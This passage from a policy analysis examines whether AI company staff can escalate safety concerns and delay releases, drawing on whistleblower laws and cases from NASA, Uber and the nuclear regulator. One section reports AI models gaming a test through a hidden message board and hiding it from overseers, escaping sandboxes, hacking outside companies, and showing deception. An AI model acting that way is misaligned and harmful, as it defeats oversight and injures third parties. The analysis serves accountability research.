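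Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is narrower and more specific than OpenAI's. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while internal documents cover other wrongdoing. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer's conduct. A February 2026 revision added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

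Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a sensible person to receive reports of policy breaches because he knows the policy best and has real authority. But he also approves releases together with the chief executive, so an engineer who thinks a release breached the policy may be reporting it to one of the two people who approved it. The president is a fallback but is also an executive, and the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a score of zero on whether it has a separate channel for reports about senior leaders.

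Meta told the institute that it was drafting a similar procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and the reports will ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who presumably also wants the models to ship.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. In the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, the company pointed to Google's code of conduct and to internal policies that outsiders can't read, and in 2026 it reported no changes. Its high score is therefore based partly on its own description of its policies. xAI has no public policy either. It says its employees may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but that helps little in an ordinary dispute about testing.

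The institute also found weaknesses in the release reviews. It urged OpenAI to remove executives' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it could not tell which internal body, if any, could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI that links a breached risk threshold to deployment decisions. If only the chief executive can block a release, escalating a concern can stop it only by changing the chief executive's mind.

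Companies' conduct can also undercut their policies. Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. Outsiders can't tell whether her opposition played any part, but colleagues may suspect that it did and be less willing to object to a launch.

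### What insiders know and expect

Employees can't use an escalation channel they don't know about. In *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to publish their policies, AIWI reports that many of the current and former frontier-company insiders it interviewed did not know about or understand their employer's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey was "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and felt uncomfortable asking. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on how to report.

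Insiders who know about the channels may not trust them. Some suspected that reporting a concern would achieve nothing or was a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such indirect harm is the hardest to prove under any policy, including OpenAI's.

AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblower charity. Most of the findings also predate the policies of late 2025 and 2026, which may have made the channels better known. They still show that the problem exists at more than one company. Any developer could survey its own staff at little expense, and the results would be far better evidence than anything an outsider can gather.

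AIWI also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards to people who report financial wrongdoing. About three quarters of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first gone to their employer, and 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented involved people who had reported internally first. An employer can hardly punish a report it doesn't know about, so most retaliation will follow internal reports even if retaliation is rare. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how often internal reports lead to retaliation.

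The initiative wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how the cases end, whether the reporters were satisfied and how many of them later leave the company. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% already publish some statistics on whistleblowing cases. None of the major AI developers regularly publishes such statistics, although Anthropic once gave some usage figures informally during a review with METR and has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy.

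Publishing case summaries and counts of safety concerns has drawbacks. At a small company, a case summary could identify the person who reported the concern. A low count could mean few problems or staff who are afraid to report them. Still, knowing how many concerns were raised before launch, and how many led to a delay or a new safeguard, would answer much of the question of whether internal channels and reviews change decisions. Outsiders now have to rely on indirect evidence.

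AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an AI company he would not name had sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

### What held up releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and agreed that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought its practical advantage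 in finding them was unclear.

The restriction clearly counts as a changed decision, and Anthropic attributes it to a test result. No public incident forced the change. It is less clear whether a written threshold required it or executives judged from the results that a general release was too dangerous. We have no record of an employee objecting to a wider release.

Later, in June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Anthropic's reviewers and the government had reached opposite conclusions about the same model. The disagreement doesn't show who was right, but passing a company's own review no longer guarantees that a model will stay available.

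The causes of OpenAI's slowdown in August are better documented. TechSpot reports that the company cited Astra's critical level of hacking ability and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also said in a statement that it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest planned training run, according to thenote.app's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

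The threshold probably did more than the attack to slow Astra, because OpenAI's framework would have required it to act even if Hugging Face had never been attacked. The attack seems to have mattered more for the wider pause, which covered other models. Axios suggested the Astra slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. Anthropic restricted Mythos earlier, but that limited who could use a finished model rather than slowing its development.

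Internal warning systems worked less well in the events that led to the pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board and used it throughout May and June to swap ideas for cheating. Staff didn't notice for weeks. The models eventually broke out of the test environment and reached the internet. Staff spotted this and cleaned up the compromised system, but two days later the models broke out again, undetected. OpenAI shut them down only after they had hacked another company in July.

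By the time of the second breakout, people at OpenAI knew that models had escaped a test, but they treated the escape as a fault in one system, repaired it, and continued testing. Perhaps somebody argued for stopping altogether and lost, or perhaps nobody thought of it. The shutdown came only after there was a victim outside the company.

Anthropic discovered its own hacking incidents only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). One model, told to attack a fictional target, had broken into a real company of the same name and taken several hundred rows of data. Another had uploaded malware to a public software registry, and the malware stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it. Anthropic later paused the training of unreleased models for several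 weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

The case closest to a release review stopping a launch on its own is that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

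According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. He takes seriously the suspicion that such announcements are marketing, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He objects to OpenAI making the decision, because a company with so much to gain from launching may not make the same choice next time.

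Jain gave the test results as the main reason for the delay. The summer's incidents probably made it easier to act on those results, and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported the decision alongside a broader push within the industry to slow down. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what standard the model had to meet, who applied it, or whether anyone on the launch team argued against the delay.

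No public account of these decisions attributes them to a hotline report or a named employee's objection. This is only weak evidence that objections didn't matter, since companies have little reason to publicise them. Employees whose tests showed that a model deceives people were also, in effect, raising a concern, and the release review gave them somewhere to send it. The 2026 cases support having a review that must respond to test results, but they offer no comparable support for hotlines.

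### Internal reports and later fines

The largest study of internal reporting systems looked at ordinary companies. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic uses. Their 2020 paper in the *Journal of Accounting Research* covered nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the fines and lawsuits the company later faced, controlling for differences such as size. Companies with more reports tended to have "fewer and lower amounts of government fines and material lawsuits", as quoted by AIWI.

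In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article based on an earlier, smaller version of the data, Stubben and Welch calculated that a one-standard-deviation increase in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

This finding helps answer a manager who sees every report as a sign of trouble, since a company with many reports may simply be one where people speak up. But the study can't establish that the reports prevented the fines. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and no statistical control fully captures how well a company is run. Stubben and Welch also didn't compare companies with and without a reporting system, because every company in their data had bought one.

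The outcomes are also a poor match for AI safety. Reports to such systems range from harassment to expense claims, and a problem with a model may harm people without leading to a fine. A benefit that builds up over three years is weak evidence about whether one report can change a launch date next week.

### Five days at Uber

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving car unit, sent a specific safety warning to people who could have acted on it. On 13 March 2018 he emailed company lawyers and executives, including the head of the unit, that test cars were routinely in accidents, that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some of the backup drivers seemed to lack proper training. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he wrote. He wanted a much smaller fleet and two people in each car. The technology news site The Information published the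 story that December.

Uber kept testing, and on 18 March one of its cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only backup driver had been watching her phone.

Uber's self-driving unit was under time pressure. The New York Times reported that staff in Arizona were preparing to impress the new chief executive with a smooth ride in April, and that the company hoped to have a driverless service by the end of the year. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

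Acting on the email might not have saved Herzberg, although a second person in the car might have seen her. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the main cause was the driver's inattention, and Miller had not predicted this particular failure. But the board also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers, which were close to what Miller had described.

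Miller had sent the right people a written warning with figures. The head of the unit could have parked the cars that afternoon, but nothing required him to either do so or explain why not. Here too, changes came only after an incident. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash, and when they resumed in December there were two people in each car.

### Columbia and the right to dissent

NASA rebuilt its internal escalation channels after losing the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing about 82 seconds after lift-off. Engineers studying the impact wanted another agency to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, traced three separate requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. Managers asked what requirement the pictures would meet, but the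 engineers couldn't name one because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and cited the NASA posters urging staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it up the chain of command, and later said he hadn't wanted to go over his superiors' heads. The board found that the engineers again had to prove that a flight was unsafe. It also described schedule pressure. NASA had promised to finish a core stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had given managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

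The board wanted a technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". NASA set one up and later revised it. Engineers and safety officers in this line of authority now answer to someone other than the manager who has to meet the launch date.

NASA also wrote a formal dissent process into its rules for managing projects. Team members can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides set out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take them to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator, and the decision goes on file. This process would have given Rocha a recognised alternative to sending an angry email or keeping quiet.

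These reforms did not give dissenters a veto. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to support the next shuttle launch because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to fly, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision, partly for that reason, and the shuttle returned safely. The safe return doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as earlier safe flights hadn't proved the O-rings sound. But Griffin knew what his experts feared when he made the decision, while the officials above Marshall in 1986 did not know what theirs feared.

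In a different case, a review led NASA to delay a shuttle launch. A valve had broken on a shuttle flight in November 2008, and NASA had planned the next launch for 12 February 2009. At a review on 20 February, managers concluded that the engineers did not yet understand the fault well enough and ordered more tests. The shuttle flew on 15 March. NASA has since used the episode to teach its staff how to handle technical disagreements.

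It is hard to say how much of this was due to the new rules. Seven people had just died after NASA refused to listen to warnings, and Congress was watching, so managers might have been more cautious in those years even under the old rules.

### Written answers at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has run a programme for differing professional opinions for more than forty years. An employee who disagrees with the agency on a technical matter can file a written opinion and propose candidates for one seat on the panel that examines it. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must give a written decision with reasons. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. The main steps have target dates, and the agency can publish the file afterwards if the employee agrees.

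This process is much fuller than any AI company has described, yet employees who use it still rarely seem to win. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the operator should not keep running it without showing that it could withstand the shaking. The agency rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September, and the plant ran throughout. Peck did get a detailed answer, and outside experts could read and assess both sides.

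Joram Hopenfeld had more success but waited far longer. In the early 1990s he began warning that the NRC's approach to cracked steam generator tubes underestimated the danger of several leaking at once. In 2001 an independent advisory committee reported that some of his points had merit and needed more research, which the NRC added to its plans, but the committee found no reason to stop using the approach. This took about a decade, and an AI company could release several generations of models in about a year.

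Researchers can use the files to study how the NRC treats dissent, but not to calculate a fair success rate. Easy disagreements get settled before anyone files, so the programme receives the hardest cases, in which the agency has usually already decided. The NRC is also a regulator, so its staff dispute the safety of somebody else's plant, and the agency loses no sales if they win.

### From recording a concern to acting on it

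None of these cases isolates the effect of a single feature of a channel, because NASA changed several at once and Uber had almost none. But some features appear only in the cases where a concern got a proper hearing.

The clearest gap at AI companies is that escalation channels aren't independent of the release schedule. NASA moved its technical authority out of the chain of managers responsible for launch dates. Anthropic sends reports to an officer who helps approve releases, and Meta plans to include its Chief AI Officer. The advantage is that the people closest to a launch understand it best and can act fastest. A company could keep that advantage and still copy each report to a board committee, so that the person who approved the release isn't the only one who sees the objection.

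Someone who hears the concern also needs the power to stop the release. The NRC's panels are fairly independent, but they only advise. Uber's executives had the power but didn't use it in time, so power helps only if the person who holds it has to make a decision.

A deadline for reply therefore matters, and for a launch it should depend on the release date. A company could adopt a rule against releasing a model while a serious safety concern about it remains unanswered, and give itself two working days to answer. A concern raised three weeks before the launch would then cause no delay, while one raised the evening before would delay it by up to two working days. An engineer could abuse this rule, though a named reporter who did so repeatedly would soon lose credibility. Anonymous reports would need a quick check first to weed out those with no substance.

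A written answer requires someone to put their name to the risk, and executives may decide differently when they have to sign a statement like "we know about this and are launching anyway." The evidence for that is mostly common sense, and Griffin launched regardless. Other benefits are more certain. The engineer learns what happened to her warning, the next review can check whether the reasons held up, and the company has records to count if it publishes statistics.

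OpenAI could fairly easily add a deadline for answering safety concerns, because it already has an anonymous line, a team that tracks each report, and a two-day target for acknowledging misconduct reports. It would have to extend that target to safety concerns, require an answer as well as an acknowledgement, and hold the launch until the answer arrived. Holding the launch would be the hardest of these changes, and no AI company has publicly promised to do it.

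## Does the law protect an engineer who reports a concern?

An engineer whose company doesn't answer her concern can take it to a government agency, but she may lose her job over it. Most US employers can fire staff at will, meaning for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower laws forbid firing people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. As of December 2026, an AI engineer's protection depends mainly on where she works and whether her company has broken a rule.

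### California's SB 53

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section doesn't protect reports of a danger that breaks no law, and doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire for red-teaming and evaluations.

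Since 1 January 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has made more of these concerns reportable. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must comply with their own published safety frameworks or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Skipping a step in a framework therefore breaks state law, as does making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports either.

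SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger even when no law has been broken. These "covered employees" are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

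LawAI notes that these definitions exclude a cyberattack directed by a person, however large, and hundreds of deaths that a model caused separately and at different times. The definition of a covered employee is also unclear. LawAI thinks it could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this definition as too narrow. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but an amendment removed them, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

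Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. The law does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These requirements go further than OpenAI's own policy on safety concerns, though a monthly update can easily arrive after the launch. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause. An employee who reports honestly on weak grounds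 may therefore have no claim if her employer works out who she is and retaliates.

If a covered employee sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same even if she had not made the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would make other staff afraid to speak up.

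Lawyers disagree about whether an employee who faces retaliation can recover damages under SB 53. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) interprets the relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees, while LawAI expects damages to be available. The law's whistleblower section mentions only injunctions and fees, but it offers them in addition to remedies under other laws. An employee who reported a breach of the law probably has the stronger claim to damages, because section 1102.5 also protects her. The state can also fine a company for retaliation, but only up to $10,000 per violation.

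In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known developers above the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was also above the revenue threshold. That count is almost a year old, and newer models have probably raised the number. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, which should give outsiders their first official indication of how much staff use the law.

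### New York's two laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its current text has no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments signed in March 2026 brought the Act close to California's law and removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For an engineer facing a deadline, the loss of that ban may matter more than the lack of a whistleblower section. The ban would have made a dangerously rushed release illegal, and section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects people who report illegal conduct.

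Large developers must still comply with their own safety frameworks. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Section 740 is older than the AI laws, covers every industry and protects AI engineers more than the RAISE Act does. According to the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, it protects people who reasonably believe that a practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The practice need not break any law, and there is no minimum number of victims. It also covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects people who refuse to take part in the practice.

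Before going to a public body, which can include a member of Congress, an employee must normally tell a supervisor about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act. A court can give her back her job and lost pay, and add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. But it can make her pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

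### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and from August 2026 the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 doesn't cover relatives, because in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI.

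Under the directive, a worker can report inside the company or directly to the authorities. She can also go public and keep her protection if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. An employer that punishes her afterwards has to prove it had another reason.

In Europe, an engineer can also more easily describe a rushed release as unlawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, attack them as an adversary would, and reduce serious risks. It sets no minimum testing time, but an engineer could argue that a test too short to find anything isn't an evaluation. The EU's whistleblower directive works through each member state's own law, though, so an engineer employed in San Francisco can't count on it even if her company sells the model in Europe.

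Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who report a concern, even if no one has broken the law, as long as they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest.

### What Congress has proposed

No US federal statute specifically protects AI staff who report a danger. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former staff who disclose breaches of the law or "failures to respond to substantial dangers" to public safety, public health or national security (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The second category could protect an engineer who reports a dangerous release that breaks no law.

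According to congress.wiki's summary, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is a bill that would let an employee who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and sue in federal court if the department didn't act. She could win back her job and receive twice her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups have written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to that committee the day it was introduced. Congress also hasn't passed any of the broader frontier AI bills that members proposed later in 2026, so they don't yet add to an engineer's protection.

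Existing federal programmes help only in limited cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. An engineer might use this route if her company misled investors about its safety testing, and the route could matter more once OpenAI and Anthropic have public shareholders. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the commission awarded only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep drop, and that its current leadership had brought just one AI-related fraud case.

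### Three engineers and one launch

Ruth, Omar and Ingrid are invented employees of a large developer in San Francisco. Ruth runs safety evaluations, and her managers have cut her testing time from three weeks to one. The company's published framework sets no minimum testing time, and she will still run every test it requires. Omar, a product engineer, learns that the company has skipped a round of red-teaming that the framework promises. Ingrid tests models for biological risks and finds that the new one gives expert-level help with a weapon, but executives still intend to launch it.

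| | Ruth | Omar | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection in California | Probably none | Yes | Yes, because such risks are part of her job |
| Where to report | No protected route for this concern alone | A manager, a colleague able to investigate, or a government agency | A manager, a covered colleague able to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority |
| Remedy for retaliation | None under these statutes | Damages and an injunction | Injunction and legal fees; damages uncertain |
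| If she or he worked in New York | Possibly protected | Protected once the RAISE Act applies | Protected whatever her job |

Ruth doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, though she might have found out in the two weeks of testing she lost. SB 53 protects people who report a specific danger, and after a shortened test she has only a doubt. The engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia's wing had the same problem. In New York she wouldn't need to show a risk of mass casualties, but she would still need a reasonable belief in a specific danger.

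The system card might give Ruth something to report. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the model's launch and forbids it to mislead readers about them. If the card describes a hurried week of testing as a thorough evaluation, she may have reasonable cause to report a breach. But the card may not come out until launch day, so reporting it could help her correct the record without giving her more time to test.

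Omar has the strongest case, and it doesn't depend on his working on safety. If his manager orders him to help ship the model, he may also be able to refuse, because section 1102.5, as Tofigh Law reproduces it, protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity. The company would probably argue that the framework never required that round of red-teaming. It might also drop the step from the framework before launch. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish a material change and a justification.

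Omar's protection depends on how precisely his company writes its framework. Staff can check whether the company ran four named tests, but they can check almost nothing if it promised only "appropriate" testing. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Ruth would have had the same protection as Omar if her company's framework had set a minimum number of testing days. Setting a minimum may be the easiest way to protect engineers who report rushed but lawful releases, but a company would have to adopt it voluntarily or a legislature would have to require it.

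Ingrid's report wouldn't automatically delay the launch. LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make companies change their plans. If a colleague outside the safety team had noticed the same danger, SB 53 might not protect him for reporting it unless he also had reasonable cause to suspect a violation of the law.

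### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim's case against xAI is the most direct public test of these protections so far. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, he alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, rejected the safety measures he wanted for the Grok chatbot and abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was to present to company leaders on AI safety.

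No court has tested these claims. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no formal answer or ruling is publicly known. Kim filed days before SpaceX's planned share offering, when bad publicity could do the most damage, and he now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, but neither fact makes his account false.

In October, Kim repeated part of the account at a New York City Council hearing. According to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, Kim said he had built systems used to train Grok and had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Asked about the dismissal, a SpaceX government relations manager answered, "I do not know about that incident." The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed the manager was lying under oath.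 Kang reports no proof from Menin, and someone in government relations may well not know why an engineer at a subsidiary lost his job.

SB 53 protects people who report a danger even if it breaks no law, but it took effect three months after Kim's dismissal, so he can't rely on it. His complaint instead ties safety to lawbreaking, as California's older law requires. He argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would break the law. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch, lists consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives rules among the areas of law he cites. A judge may question whether a warning about future offences counts as reporting a breach.

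SB 53 might not have settled the matter even if it had applied. Kim would have had to show that managing critical safety incidents was part of his job. His warning about biological weapons could fit the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but ordinary bombs aren't on its list of weapons.

### Dismissals at OpenAI and a complaint at Microsoft

OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. To tell whether a dismissal like this is retaliation, one would need to know what the information was, who received it, and whether the researchers had raised a concern beforehand. A company needs rules against leaks, since a stolen model or a published attack method could do harm. But a safety researcher can hardly describe a danger to anyone without using confidential information, so a company that wants to punish a critic can often find a breach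 of those rules.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. He says OpenAI dismissed him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers, and that he had removed anything sensitive from it first. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Under SB 53, if a covered employee in such a dispute showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove its account of the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence, though the employee would need the money and patience to get that far.

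Shane Jones complained in public while still working as an engineering manager at Microsoft. In late 2023 he found that users could get around the safeguards on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 image generator, which Microsoft used in Copilot Designer. He reported this inside Microsoft and then published an open letter, which he says the company's lawyers told him to take down. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, asking Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards.

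Within days, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about. According to AIWI's summary of the case, the company has since updated some safety features but never took the product off the market. Microsoft did change course, but by less than Jones had asked. The publicity probably mattered more than any legal protection. Violent and sexual images would also fall far outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

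### Six cases that all led to change

Jones is one of six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection of case studies. The others are Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement; Frances Haugen of Facebook; Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google; and Lukasz Krupski of Tesla. AIWI found that all six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that "some form of company-level change" followed every time.

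The finding shows that a single employee can sometimes get a large company to change, but not how likely that is. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, the six with named whistleblowers and 16 in which staff spoke anonymously to journalists. Named whistleblowers become well known partly because something happened after they spoke. The six cases would look the same even if nothing had changed in any of the cases AIWI left out.

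"Company-level change" also covers very different results. Google ended the censored search engine for China that Poulson had opposed, which is a clear change, though he was one of many objectors. Gebru lost her job in a dispute over her research on AI risks, and the change in her case was a reorganisation of Google's ethics work. AIWI acknowledges that the link between Kokotajlo's case and later legislation is unknown, and it did not ask the companies for their side. No AI developer postponed a model to allow more testing in any of the six cases.

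The personal results were mixed. Three of the six founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and one still works at the company where the concern arose. Krupski won both of his legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he remains unemployed, and a court cannot make another employer hire him.

All 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists, a route that neither SB 53 nor New York's section 740 expressly protects. The people involved seem to have trusted anonymity more than the law. But anonymity isn't secure either. According to one of the disclosures, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to search internal messages, email and documents and identify which employees had access to leaked information.

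### How often whistleblowers suffer, and how often they win

Research on other industries gives a rough idea of the risk. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Finance*. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. These employees had exposed major scandals, so the figure is weak evidence of the risk to an engineer who asks the compliance team for another week.

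Surveys of ordinary staff capture smaller disputes, but their results vary widely. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US membership organisation for compliance professionals, found that 44% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2017 said they had suffered retaliation, and 79% in 2020. Employers' behaviour is very unlikely to have changed that much in three years. The survey counts what employees perceived as retaliation, including being ignored or left out.

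Employees rarely won early cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which since 2002 has protected employees of listed companies who report fraud. The law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases decided at the Labor Department's first stage and 6.5% of those decided on appeal within the department. Some of the claims were presumably weak, and employees who settled may have received something without being counted as winners.

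Moberly found that many employees lost over whether the Act applied, such as whether it covered their employer or the kind of wrongdoing they had reported, before anyone examined why the company had dismissed them. SB 53 leaves room for similar arguments over who is a covered employee and which dangers are catastrophic. The proposed federal Act would protect a wider range of reports, but AI staff would still have to take their complaints to the Labor Department first.

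## Does resigning or signing a joint letter change company decisions?

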